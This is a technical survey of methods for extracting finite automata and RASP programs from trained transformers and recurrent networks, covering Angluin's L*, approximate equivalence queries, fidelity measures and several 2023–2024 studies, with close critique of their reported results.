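# Extracting automata and symbolic programs from trained transformers and language models

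## What is extracted, and how a model is questioned

Automaton extraction is a way to study a trained neural network by building a much simpler object that gives the same answers. This object, called a surrogate, may be a finite automaton, a grammar or a short program. Anyone can follow a three-state surrogate by hand on any input. Surrogates also make it easier to prove things. One can find out whether an automaton ever accepts a forbidden string by searching a finite diagram, but no method that simple works on a network's weights. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) motivate extraction by arguing that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, whereas a person can reason about a surrogate as a whole.

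Many of the experiments use artificial languages. A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row. A researcher who trains a model on such a set, called the target language, knows the right answer for every string, but the model may learn a slightly different set. A surrogate has to match the model, including its mistakes. Its fidelity is the rate at which the two agree on a stated set of inputs.

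### The transformer, from outside and inside

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Viewed from outside, it is a function that takes a string of tokens from a finite alphabet, which for a language model is its vocabulary. It returns either a label, such as accept or reject, or a probability for every possible next token, including one that ends the string.

The model first turns each token into a vector that encodes both the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a position-wise part. For every position, attention computes a set of weights over the positions of the string (in a text-generating model, only those up to the current one) and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The position-wise part is a small feed-forward network that applies the same function to each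 vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. A last linear map turns the final vector into a label or into probabilities. Weiss (2022) points out in *Neural Sequence Models* that information passes between positions only through attention, so the feed-forward part alone could not detect that a token occurs twice.

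A transformer has no obvious counterpart to an automaton's state. It processes all positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, however long the string. Older recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry a vector forward, much as an automaton carries its state. Weiss, who had extracted automata from recurrent networks, found no established model that serves the same purpose for transformers. Some researchers have since fitted automata to transformers anyway, because an automaton can match a function however the transformer computes it. Others look for a kind of surrogate closer to the transformer's architecture.

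### Automata, and what a state is

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track only of which of finitely many states it is in. Its definition consists of the states, the alphabet, a start state, the accepting states, and exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if it begins in the start state and is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages.

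The strings without two consecutive 0s form a regular language, which Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, include among their introductory examples. Three states are enough for it:

- A, the start state: no 00 so far, and the last symbol is not a 0.
- B: no 00 so far, but the last symbol is a 0.
- C: the string already contains 00.

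The symbol 1 leads from A or B to A. The symbol 0 leads from A to B and from B to C. Every symbol leads from C back to C. States A and B accept, and C rejects. C is a garbage state because any string that reaches it is rejected, however it continues.

The number three comes from the language itself. A continuation w separates two prefixes u and v if exactly one of the strings uw and vw belongs to the language. The prefixes 1 and 10 are both in the language, but the continuation 0 separates them, because 10 is in the language and 100 is not. No continuation separates 1 from 1011. Grouping prefixes that no continuation separates puts every binary string into one of three classes. These are the states A, B and C, and each one records everything about the prefix that can still affect whether the full string belongs to the language. In general, a language is regular exactly when the number of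 classes is finite, and its smallest DFA has one state per class (the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s).

The theorem also shows which languages DFAs cannot recognise. In the language of balanced brackets, the prefixes "(", "((", "(((" and so on all belong to different classes, because a given number of closing brackets completes only one of them. There are infinitely many classes, so no DFA recognises the language. A DFA can be correct only up to some fixed nesting depth.

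A Moore machine has states and transitions like a DFA, but its states can carry labels from any finite set instead of only accept and reject. Adriaensen and Maene need the extra labels because researchers train transformers on several tasks. A common one is character prediction, where the model predicts after every prefix which symbols may follow and whether the string may end there. With two symbols and an end marker, there are 2³ = 8 possible labels. In the example above, state A would carry the label "0, 1 or end", state B "1 or end", and state C the empty label, because neither a symbol nor the end marker may follow.

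For language models the natural counterpart is the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA. Each state carries a probability distribution over the next symbol, with termination as one of the options, and the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose state A gives 0.4 to the symbol 0, 0.4 to the symbol 1 and 0.2 to stopping, while state B gives 0.8 to the symbol 1 and 0.2 to stopping. The string 01 then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064. Any string with 00 in it has probability zero, so the garbage state has no work left to do. (Weighted automata are more general still: they compute a number for each string by multiplying one matrix per symbol.)

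Probabilities are harder to compare than labels because a network hardly ever returns exactly the same distribution after two different prefixes. Weiss notes that a learner requiring exact equality would give nearly every prefix its own state. Anyone who extracts a PDFA therefore has to decide how close two distributions must be to count as equal, and the size of the automaton depends on that choice.

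### Learning an automaton from questions

Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard in general. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) gave an efficient algorithm, L*, for a learner who can choose which questions to ask. The learner can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and is told whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner submits an automaton and either is told that it is correct or receives a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong. Angluin calls a source that can answer both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher.

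L* keeps the results in an observation table. The rows are prefixes, the columns are suffixes, and each cell holds the result for the prefix followed by the suffix. A prefix's row records how it behaves under the continuations tried so far, so the table gives a finite approximation of the classes in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Prefixes with different rows must belong to different states, while those with equal rows share a state until a new suffix separates them. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) describe words with equal rows as equivalent relative to a set of test words.

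Before L* can read an automaton off the table, the table must pass two checks:

- It must be closed. For every prefix in the table and every symbol, the prefix extended by that symbol must have a row that some prefix in the table already has. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that does not exist yet. L* repairs the gap by adding the extended prefix.
- It must be consistent. If two prefixes have equal rows, their rows must remain equal after both take on the same further symbol. Otherwise one state would need two different successors on that symbol. L* repairs the clash by adding a suffix, made of the symbol and the old suffix on which the extended rows differ.

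For the language of strings without 00, the procedure is short enough to follow by hand. L* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and suffix. Membership queries on the empty string, 0 and 1 all return positive answers. The rows of the table are therefore identical, so it passes both checks, and the first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that accepts every string.

The equivalence query fails. Suppose it returns the counterexample 00. L* adds any missing prefixes of 00 to the table, including 00 itself, so the table's prefixes are now the empty string, 0 and 00. It then runs membership queries on their one-symbol extensions. The enlarged table is closed but not consistent. The empty string and 0 have equal rows because both are in the language, but appending 0 to each gives 0, which is in the language, and 00, which is not. L* therefore adds the suffix 0 as a second column.

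| Prefix | Alone | Followed by 0 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | reject | reject | C |
| 1 | accept | accept | A |
| 01 | accept | accept | A |
| 000 | reject | reject | C |
| 001 | reject | reject | C |

The table now has three different rows, so the hypothesis has three states. The table also gives the transitions. For example, the row of 01 equals the row of the empty string, so the symbol 1 leads from B back to A. This hypothesis is the correct automaton, so the second equivalence query succeeds. The table's fourteen cells contain only eleven distinct strings, so eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries are enough to determine the language for strings of every length. The method is almost the same for Moore machines, except that the cells hold labels instead of accept and reject.

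For a regular language, L* always ends with the smallest correct DFA, in time polynomial in the number of its states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that this requires the results of both kinds of query to conform to one regular language. A neural network may well fail this condition, since its language need not be regular. Even where the language is nearly regular, L* makes no allowance for noise. It treats a single misclassification as a fact about the language and adds whatever states are needed to reproduce it.

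### Approximating the equivalence query

Answering a membership query takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are harder, and *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) identifies them as the greatest challenge in using L*. Two DFAs are easy to compare by walking through both in parallel and inspecting every pair of states that the same string reaches. If the DFAs have m and n states, there are at most mn pairs. A transformer has no list of states to pair up, and testing every string is infeasible because there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ binary strings of length 100.

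Random testing is the substitute that needs only the model's outputs. Angluin (1988) proposed it in *Queries and Concept Learning* with human experts in mind, since they can classify single cases but can hardly be expected to confirm that a whole theory is correct. The learner compares the hypothesis with the model on random strings. A string on which they differ serves as the counterexample. If they agree on every string, the learner treats the hypothesis as correct and stops.

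How many strings to draw depends on two numbers. The tolerance ε is the share of disagreement one is willing to overlook, and δ is the risk one is willing to run of overlooking more than that. At the i-th equivalence query the learner draws

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\,\ln 2\right)$$

strings, rounded up. The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. If hypothesis and model disagree on more than a share ε of the distribution, a single draw misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent draws all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Putting n(i) in place of n gives δ/2ⁱ. Over all the queries of a run these risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. The term with i is there because a run may contain many equivalence queries, each of them a fresh chance to let a bad hypothesis through.

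With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner draws 369 strings at the first query and 993 at the tenth. This takes little compute for a small model but more for a larger one. Da Silva and Yovine, who use the same formula on trees instead of strings, set both ε and δ to 0.005 for their artificial targets but relaxed them to 0.05 for a transformer, because each sample takes a full pass through the network. By the formula, this cuts the first query from 1,199 samples to 74.

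A counterexample from such a test proves that the hypothesis differs from the model, because the model has classified the string, while a pass is only statistical evidence that they agree. If a run hits its time limit before any hypothesis passes, its last hypothesis has no guarantee, not even a statistical one.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution from which the strings are drawn. If all binary strings of length 32 are equally likely, only about one in 750 avoids 00. A surrogate that rejects everything therefore disagrees with a model that accepts exactly those strings on only 0.13 per cent of inputs, which is within a tolerance of 1 per cent, and a test of 369 random strings would miss the error about 61 per cent of the time. L* would not propose this surrogate, since its table already contains strings that the model accepts. But the same problem arises for any surrogate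 that is wrong only on strings the sampler rarely produces, and valid strings are often rare in a language with strict rules.

This work follows the pattern of extraction from recurrent networks, where experiments also showed that weakness. In the 1990s Omlin and Giles observed that the vectors inside a trained recurrent network tend to gather in small regions, so they treated each region as a state and read off the transitions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, first presented in 2018, instead used the network as L*'s teacher. They handled equivalence queries by comparing each hypothesis with a coarse partition of the network's state space, which they refined where it proved wrong. They tested this method against plain random testing on two networks trained to recognize balanced brackets mixed with letters,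 allowing 400 seconds for each extraction. Random testing produced automata that were correct only to nesting depths of 2 and 3, because a random string over 28 symbols almost never contains properly nested brackets. The partition method's automata were correct to depth 8 on both networks, though Weiss and colleagues note that agreement with the partition does not prove agreement with the network. The counterexamples also revealed errors in the networks themselves. One network had a perfect score on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings of simple email addresses, but within seconds the procedure found that it accepted the invalid address "25.net".

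### RASP: programs shaped like a transformer

Unlike an automaton, a transformer does not read its input one symbol at a time from left to right. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language that follows the order of a transformer's computation. A variable in a RASP program holds either a sequence as long as the input or a square grid with one row and one column for each position. Every program starts with two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program can transform sequences element by element, for example by adding 1 to every entry. To move information between positions, it must use a pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`.

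`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and produces a square grid of true and false entries. Each row marks the positions whose keys satisfy the comparison with that row's query. `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence of values and returns, for each row, the average of the marked values. If a row marks only one position, `aggregate` returns that position's value unchanged, so in that case the values can be letters as well as numbers.

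Reversing a string takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "abc" the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 2, 1, 0. Each output position selects the one input position whose index equals its query:

| Output position | Query | a (key 0) | b (key 1) | c (key 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | false | false | true | c |
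| 1 | 1 | false | true | false | b |
| 2 | 0 | true | false | false | a |

RASP computes the `length` in the first line by marking every position in the grid, averaging a sequence that has 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, and taking the inverse. For "abc" the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. Reversal therefore needs two rounds of selecting and aggregating, one to find the length and another to move the letters, so a transformer that follows this program needs two layers. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions in each row. When the grid marks equal letters, `selector_width` turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs.

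Each operation has a counterpart in the architecture. The grid corresponds to an attention pattern, the averaging to the mixing that attention performs, and the element-by-element operations to the position-wise layers. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights, adds that the sequences a program has computed so far correspond roughly to the contents of the residual stream. These matches are inexact. RASP either marks a position or leaves it out, while real attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. A trained network also need not keep its intermediate results separate, as a program does with its variables.

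RASP has no loops whose number of rounds depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers at will. Its inventors do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or translation system in it, since no programmer could write one in any other language either. They devised RASP for going from an idea to an architecture. Extraction, a form of decompilation, goes the other way, from trained weights to a program with the same input-output behaviour.

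### Measuring the match

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of test cases on which surrogate and model give the same answer. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on strings of length 32 and compute the agreement rate on the last ten positions of strings of length 100, to measure fidelity well beyond the training length. They also report a harsher measure, the average correct length, which is the average number of positions before the first mistake. A surrogate that errs independently on one position in a hundred agrees with the model on 99 per cent of positions, but its average correct length over 101 positions is only about 63. For decompiled programs, the corresponding measure is match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which program and transformer produce the same output.

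These numbers can conflict even on the same test set. For a language of brackets nested at most two deep, Adriaensen and Maene's extracted machines agreed with the transformers on every one of the last ten positions, yet their average correct length was only 45 out of a possible 101. This is probably because a long test string has usually broken some rule before it ends, after which the machine and the transformer both keep giving the same answer, so their disagreements come earlier. An agreement rate means little unless we know how the test strings were generated and how often a constant answer would have been right on them.

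None of the three measures assesses correctness. A faithful surrogate for the email network would have to reproduce its mistake of accepting "25.net". Adriaensen and Maene therefore report two sets of scores, one for the transformer against the target language and one for the extracted machine against the transformer. If the surrogate is wrong about the language, the two sets show whether the network learnt the wrong thing or the extraction introduced the error.

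All of these figures also concern only outputs. L* alone cannot show that an automaton matches the model's computation, which is a stronger claim. When L* succeeds, it returns the smallest automaton for the language the model recognises, so two networks that accept the same strings by entirely different means would yield the same automaton. To argue that a network works through the automaton's states, a researcher has to examine the network's internals, for instance by checking whether its activations form groups that correspond to those states.

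A RASP program makes the stronger claim easier to test because it specifies particular attention patterns. Weiss trained a two-layer transformer to reverse strings and compared its attention with the program above. The second-layer head visually matched `flip`. The first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program spreads its attention evenly over the string to compute the length. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) therefore lists reversal as a partial match. The trained head may well use a shortcut, since the index of the last position is the length minus one, so a network can get the length from that index without averaging.

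## Controlled experiments: automata from transformers trained on regular languages

In 2024 two research groups adapted the partition method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. The method needs a vector that summarizes everything the network has read so far. Transformers have no such vector, so each group had to choose a substitute. Both groups used regular languages whose correct automata have only a few states, which makes it easier to see where an extraction went wrong.

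### The equivalence query, step by step

Suppose L* has proposed an automaton and needs a string on which it disagrees with the network. The method divides the space of the network's state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton. At first a single region covers the whole space. The method then explores the network and the hypothesis in parallel, shortest strings first:

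1. It begins with the empty string and pairs the region of the network's initial vector with the start state of the hypothesis.
2. It takes the next vector from the queue and compares the network's answer with that of the hypothesis. If the answers differ, the string that led there is a counterexample and the query ends.
3. If it has already explored this vector's region, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it extends the string by each symbol of the alphabet, which gives a new vector and a new hypothesis state each time, and adds the vectors to the queue.
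4. If a new vector falls in an explored region whose partner is a different hypothesis state, the two automata conflict, and the method has to find out which of them is wrong.
5. If the queue runs empty, it accepts the hypothesis.

The language of strings without 00 shows how step 4 works. In this example, the hypothesis is the correct three-state automaton and there is only one region. The empty string pairs the region with state A. The symbol 0 leads to another vector in the same region, but the hypothesis moves to state B. Because L* only proposes minimal automata, some continuation must distinguish A from B. Here the continuation 0 does, so the method appends it to both prefixes and runs the network on 0 and 00. If the network rejects 0 or accepts 00, the hypothesis is wrong about that string, which becomes the counterexample. If the network accepts 0 and rejects 00, the hypothesis is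 right about both strings and the region is too coarse, because it contains two prefixes that the network distinguishes. The method then splits the region with a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, and restarts the walk.

Each split normally adds one region, so the number of regions grows slowly, and every state in the final automaton can be traced to a concrete input.

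Starting with one region can make the method stop too early. The first hypothesis that L* makes for the same language is a single state that accepts everything, and with one region and one state, no conflict can arise. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, and all three vectors lie in the same region, so the queue runs empty and the method accepts the hypothesis without trying 00. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by making the first split along up to ten dimensions at once, which gives as many as 1,024 regions, and by checking a few extra strings before accepting any hypothesis. When they switched both safeguards off, average agreement between automata and recurrent networks fell from 88–100 per cent to 54–75 per cent on a set of randomly generated languages.

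With the safeguards on, the method took under a second to recover the correct automaton from a well-trained recurrent network for each of the seven Tomita languages. These small languages over 0 and 1 date from 1982 and are the usual benchmark for automaton extraction. L* did not finish on networks that had learnt badly, which reached only 74 to 79 per cent accuracy on targets with ten states and ten symbols. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the size of the extracted automata from 113–141 states to 728–830, but improved agreement on strings of length 1,000 by only three to six percentage points.

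### A recurrent network as go-between

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used BERT, an encoder that adds a special token to the start of the string and classifies the string from that token's final vector. They treated this vector as the closest equivalent of a state. Because the transformer does not update the vector symbol by symbol, they trained a small recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. They trained the network to give the same label as the transformer and to end each string with a similar vector. The network also reused the transformer's final classification layer, with its weights frozen.

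For each language they generated on the order of 1,000 strings, about half of them in the language. They report three agreement rates:

| Language | Membership depends on | Transformer and language | Imitator and transformer | DFA and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4, 7; Mod 2, Mod 4; (aa)\*, (abab)\* | simple patterns | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| D2 | balance, nesting depth at most 2 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
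| D4 | balance, nesting depth at most 4 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s later | 0.922 | 0.900 | 0.973 |
| Tomita 5 | even number of 0s and of 1s | 0.531 | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.760 |
| Mod 3 | binary number divisible by 3 | 0.478 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
| Mod 5 | binary number divisible by 5 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 0.722 |
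| Parity | whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.996 |

The split between success and failure makes sense, because a binary number's divisibility by 2 or 4 depends only on its last one or two digits, while divisibility by 3 or 5 depends on all of them. Tomita 5, Tomita 6 and Parity also require a modular count over the whole string, which transformers are known to struggle with. When the transformer learnt the language perfectly, the extracted DFA also matched it without error.

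The rates between 0.69 and 0.76 are harder to interpret because the table omits the proper baseline, which is the share of strings that get the transformer's more frequent answer. Zhang and colleagues regard these rates as far better than chance, which they put at one half. Half the strings belong to the language, but the transformer may not accept exactly half of them. If it accepts 75 per cent, a one-state automaton that accepts everything agrees with it at a rate of 0.75.

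This matters most for Parity. L* extracted the DFA by querying an imitator that agrees with the transformer on only 49.9 per cent of strings, yet the DFA agrees with the transformer, which L* never queried, on 99.6 per cent. If both rates refer to the same strings, the imitator differs from the transformer on 50.06 per cent of them and the DFA differs from the transformer on 0.37 per cent. The DFA and the imitator must then differ from each other on at least 49.69 per cent, which makes the DFA a bad copy of the network it was extracted from.

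Most of these results would make sense if the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer. It would then be right about half the time on balanced data, which fits the 0.501. A one-state DFA that always gives that answer would agree with the transformer on almost every string, and the extraction method can easily return such a DFA if it stops too early. This would not explain the imitator's result, since a recurrent network should easily copy a constant answer. Its training may have failed, or the table may contain a misprint. The share of strings that the transformer accepts would show whether its answers are nearly constant. Without that figure, the 0.996 is not evidence that the DFA captured anything the transformer had learnt about parity.

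The same oddity appears in milder form in the rows for Tomita 3, Tomita 6, Mod 3 and Mod 5, where the DFA matches the transformer better than the imitator does. For Tomita 6, the gap means that the DFA and the imitator differ on at least 23 per cent of strings. In these cases, L* probably stopped before its automaton matched the imitator.

Where the transformer had not fully learnt the language, as with Tomita 3 and Mod 3, the DFAs grew to about 30 states, while the correct ones typically have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take the large automata as a sign that transformers memorise sequences instead of finding the underlying rule, and contrast this with recurrent networks, whose extracted automata they describe as generally simple. The contrast is doubtful, because Weiss and colleagues obtained automata with hundreds of states from badly trained recurrent networks. L* turns any irregular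 behaviour into extra states, whatever the architecture. Some of the 30 states may also come from the imitator, which gets one string in ten wrong on Tomita 3.

Matching the vectors helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained the imitator on labels alone, agreement between the DFA and the transformer fell from 0.76 to 0.51 on Tomita 6 and from 0.95 to 0.90 on D4. The choice of architecture mattered less. With other recurrent networks, or with two compact variants of BERT, agreement stayed at 1.0 on Tomita 1 and 7 and ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 on Tomita 3.

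### Reading states off the transformer itself

Adriaensen and Maene partition the transformer's own activations just before the unembedding, the last linear map, instead of using an imitator. The transformer cannot compute its next vector from the current one, so each step of the parallel walk requires running it again on the lengthened string. Otherwise they follow Weiss and colleagues, using a version of L* that learns Moore machines.

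Their transformers are tiny, with one layer, four attention heads and a residual stream of 16 numbers per position. Each one trained on 10,000 strings of length 32, and its task was to predict the state of the target automaton after every symbol. The tests used 1,000 strings of length 100. Besides Parity and two bracket languages, D1 and D2, the targets were:

- Ones, the strings that contain only 1s.
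- First, the strings that begin with 1.
- G2 and G3, which model a corridor of two or three squares. The two symbols mean a step left and a step right, and a step against the wall has no effect.

For each language they trained three transformers and gave each extraction 30 seconds. The table lists accuracy on the last ten positions, followed by the average correct length out of a possible 101:

| Language | Transformer against target | Machine against transformer | Target machine extracted |
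|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.650 / 59.3 | 0.650 / 59.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Ones | 1.000 / 101 | 1.000 / 101 | 3 of 3 |
| G2 | 1.000 / 101 | 1.000 / 101 | 3 of 3 |
| G3 | 0.950 / 77.1 | 0.950 / 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| D1 | 0.996 / 88.1 | 0.996 / 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| D2 | 1.000 / 45.0 | 1.000 / 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.458 / 17.1 | 0.496 / 17.9 | 2 of 3 |

For five of the seven languages, all three runs returned the target machine, each within 0.3 seconds. The two pairs of scores in those rows must be identical, because comparing the transformer with the extracted machine is the same as comparing it with the target. Adriaensen and Maene attribute the remaining errors in such cases to the transformer, which is fair when judging how well it learned the language. But a faithful extraction would also reproduce the transformer's mistakes, so these errors count against the extracted machine's fidelity. The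 transformers trained on G3 make their first mistake after 77 positions on average, and the extracted machine reproduces none of their mistakes.

In the extreme case, parity, the transformers tracked the language for about 17 positions and did no better than chance at the end of long strings. Yet two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state machine, in 0.24 and 0.12 seconds. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 49.6% of the late positions, which is about chance.

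This happens because the walk through the two automata tries short strings first and continues only from regions it has not yet explored. The transformer gets short strings right, so L* learns the correct automaton from them, and the walk runs out of new regions before it reaches the lengths at which the transformer fails. The method then accepts an automaton that disagrees with the transformer on longer strings. Adriaensen and Maene say they expect to recover the target if the transformer has learnt the language perfectly beyond the length that the search checks. They also write that the method returns a large automaton at the time limit when a transformer generalises badly to longer strings, but only one of the three Parity runs ended that way.

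A few long random strings would have exposed the error. If the machine and the transformer disagree on half of all strings of length 100, the chance that ten random strings of that length all miss the disagreement is 1 in 1,024. The random strings that Weiss and colleagues added for their small languages had at most ten symbols, which is too short to expose the error here. Recovering the right machine therefore does not show that the transformer has learnt the language, although the method does recover the right machine from a transformer that has.

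### Garbage states and valid-only training

Some earlier studies trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, much as a language model trains on text that people actually wrote. Adriaensen and Maene repeated their experiment under this condition:

| Language | Transformer against target | Machine against transformer | Target machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.417 / 42.7 | 1.000 / 101 | 0 of 3 |
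| Ones | 0.000 / 10.2 | 1.000 / 101 | 0 of 3 |
| G2 | 1.000 / 101 | 1.000 / 101 | 3 of 3 |
| G3 | 0.992 / 93.8 | 0.992 / 93.8 | 3 of 3 |
| D1 | 0.000 / 17.0 | 1.000 / 97.0 | 2 of 3 |
| D2 | 0.000 / 10.6 | 0.621 / 35.3 | 0 of 3 |
| Parity | 0.471 / 15.5 | 0.517 / 15.9 | 2 of 3 |

The results for G2, G3 and Parity were much the same as before, but those for the other four languages changed. Each of these four has a garbage state, which no valid string passes through, so the transformer is never trained on an example of it. For Ones, First and D1, the extraction produced small machines that closely match the transformers. Adriaensen and Maene identify these as the target machines without the garbage state. For Ones, this leaves a single state that accepts everything.

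The scores of 0.000 look worse than they are. Once the automaton for Ones reads a 0, it stays in the garbage state to the end of the string, and it must have reached that state before the last ten positions in practically every test string. A transformer therefore gets all ten positions right if it has learnt the garbage state and all ten wrong if it hasn't. So the perfect score for Ones in the first experiment and the zero in the second both depend mainly on whether the transformer has learnt that state.

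For D2, none of the three extractions finished in time, and the machines matched the transformers at only 0.621. Training does not show a model what to do after an invalid symbol. Adriaensen and Maene point to a known bias of transformers towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input symbol changes. The machines for Ones, First and D1 fit that bias, since all three are less sensitive than the true languages and still accept every training string. The D2 transformers evidently learned something more complicated.

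The D1 row contradicts the text. It lists the target machine as extracted in two of three runs. When a run returns the target, the machine's agreement with the transformer must equal the transformer's accuracy against the target, which averages 0.000. With two such runs, the average agreement could be at most one third, but the table lists 1.000. The average correct lengths do not fit either. The transformers average 17.0, a total of 51 over three runs, so even with a perfect 101 in the remaining run, the machines' average could be at most about 51, not 97. The "2 of 3" is probably a slip, or it counts machines that match the target apart from the garbage state. All the other numbers in the row are consistent with the text's description of the garbage state as missing.

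The effect of valid-only training can go unnoticed under sequence accuracy, a common measure of character prediction. A string counts as accepted if the model marks every symbol as allowed and marks the end as allowed after the last one. One symbol marked as forbidden is enough for rejection, so the model's predictions after that symbol don't affect the score.

Suppose the target language is D1, the strings 01, 0101 and so on, but the model has learnt the corridor G2, with the right labels on its two squares. On the string 001, the first 0 moves it to the second square, where it marks only 1 as allowed. The next symbol is 0, so the string is correctly counted as rejected. The model, however, treats the extra 0 as a step against the wall and stays on the second square. The final 1 returns it to the first square, where it marks both another 0 and the end as allowed, although a model of D1 should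 allow nothing. Its sequence accuracy is still perfect. Adriaensen and Maene point out that, in general, the machine for a corridor of n squares gets a perfect score on brackets nested at most n − 1 deep.

This matters if one wants to know whether the model itself has learnt the garbage state. A perfect score shows only that the model and the scoring rule together recognise D1, because the rule records the violation even if the model does not. Several studies of what transformers can learn have combined character prediction with sequence accuracy. Some of them also trained only on valid strings, so the training data contained no example of the garbage state and the score could not reveal its absence.

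### Is the intermediate network necessary?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using an imitator. First, a transformer has no transition from one state to the next. Second, its position encodings give the same token different vectors at different positions, which they describe as non-determinism. The second reason is weak, because L* only needs a fixed answer for each string, and a trained transformer provides one. The lack of a transition is an obstacle, but only to the search for counterexamples.

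Adriaensen and Maene call the imitator redundant. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must simulate the automaton's state, and that it can do so by mapping the whole prefix directly to that state. They also object that a DFA extracted through an imitator reflects the imitator's state space, not the transformer's. The results support this objection, at least for hard languages. The imitator fails to reproduce a tenth of the transformer's answers on Tomita 3, and half of them on Parity, before L* begins. But the two papers test different models on mostly different languages, so their results don't directly compare the methods.

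The direct approach also has the difficulty that two prefixes can share the same vector before a transformer's unembedding and still have different futures. In a recurrent network, prefixes with the same state vector have the same future, because later outputs depend only on that vector and the symbols that follow. Suppose a transformer is trained only to classify strings, accepting those without 00 and rejecting the rest. It should accept both 1 and 10, and it could give them identical final vectors, even though adding a 0 makes the second string invalid and leaves the first valid. The transformer can still classify the longer strings correctly because it processes the whole string again when the 0 is added.

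In such a case the regions no longer correspond to states, and the support vector machine has nothing to separate. L* would still build its table from correct answers, but the search for counterexamples would work less well. Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment avoids this problem because the training labels are the states, which forces the final vectors to differ. Their method can also be applied to models trained on other tasks, but their results do not show that it works as well on a transformer trained only to accept or reject.

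### Testing alone: the TAYSIR competition

One can also ignore the network's internals and look for counterexamples only by testing. Entrants in a 2023 competition used this black-box approach to extract automata from transformers before Zhang and colleagues, who believed their own method was the first to do so. For the competition, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023, *TAYSIR Competition*) trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 classifiers and 10 language models for participants to replace with simpler surrogates. Over 40 teams registered, and seven submitted at least one surrogate. The error rate counted for half of the score, and memory use and computing time for a quarter each (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023, *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*).

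The competition provides little evidence about transformers, because only one model in each track was a transformer and all the others were recurrent. The transformer classifier had one layer, vectors of 12 numbers and an alphabet of 64 symbols. The transformer language model had eight layers, vectors of 256 numbers and an alphabet of 33 symbols, and was trained on natural-language data.

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning method. It used L* and a related algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, and tested each hypothesis on generated strings and on the validation data supplied with the models. The Kearns–Vazirani algorithm uses the same kinds of query as L* but needs one round per state, which made it practical to stop early on networks whose behaviour no finite automaton can match.

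They extracted a two-state DFA from the transformer classifier. Mayr and colleagues, who came second, also extracted a two-state machine, using 129 membership queries and one equivalence query. Their machine made no errors on the validation strings or the hidden test strings. L* needs 1 + 64 + 64 = 129 membership queries to cover the empty string, the 64 single symbols and the 64 extensions of one of those symbols. If that is how the count arose, L* built the machine from strings of at most two symbols and relied on the equivalence query to check it on longer ones.

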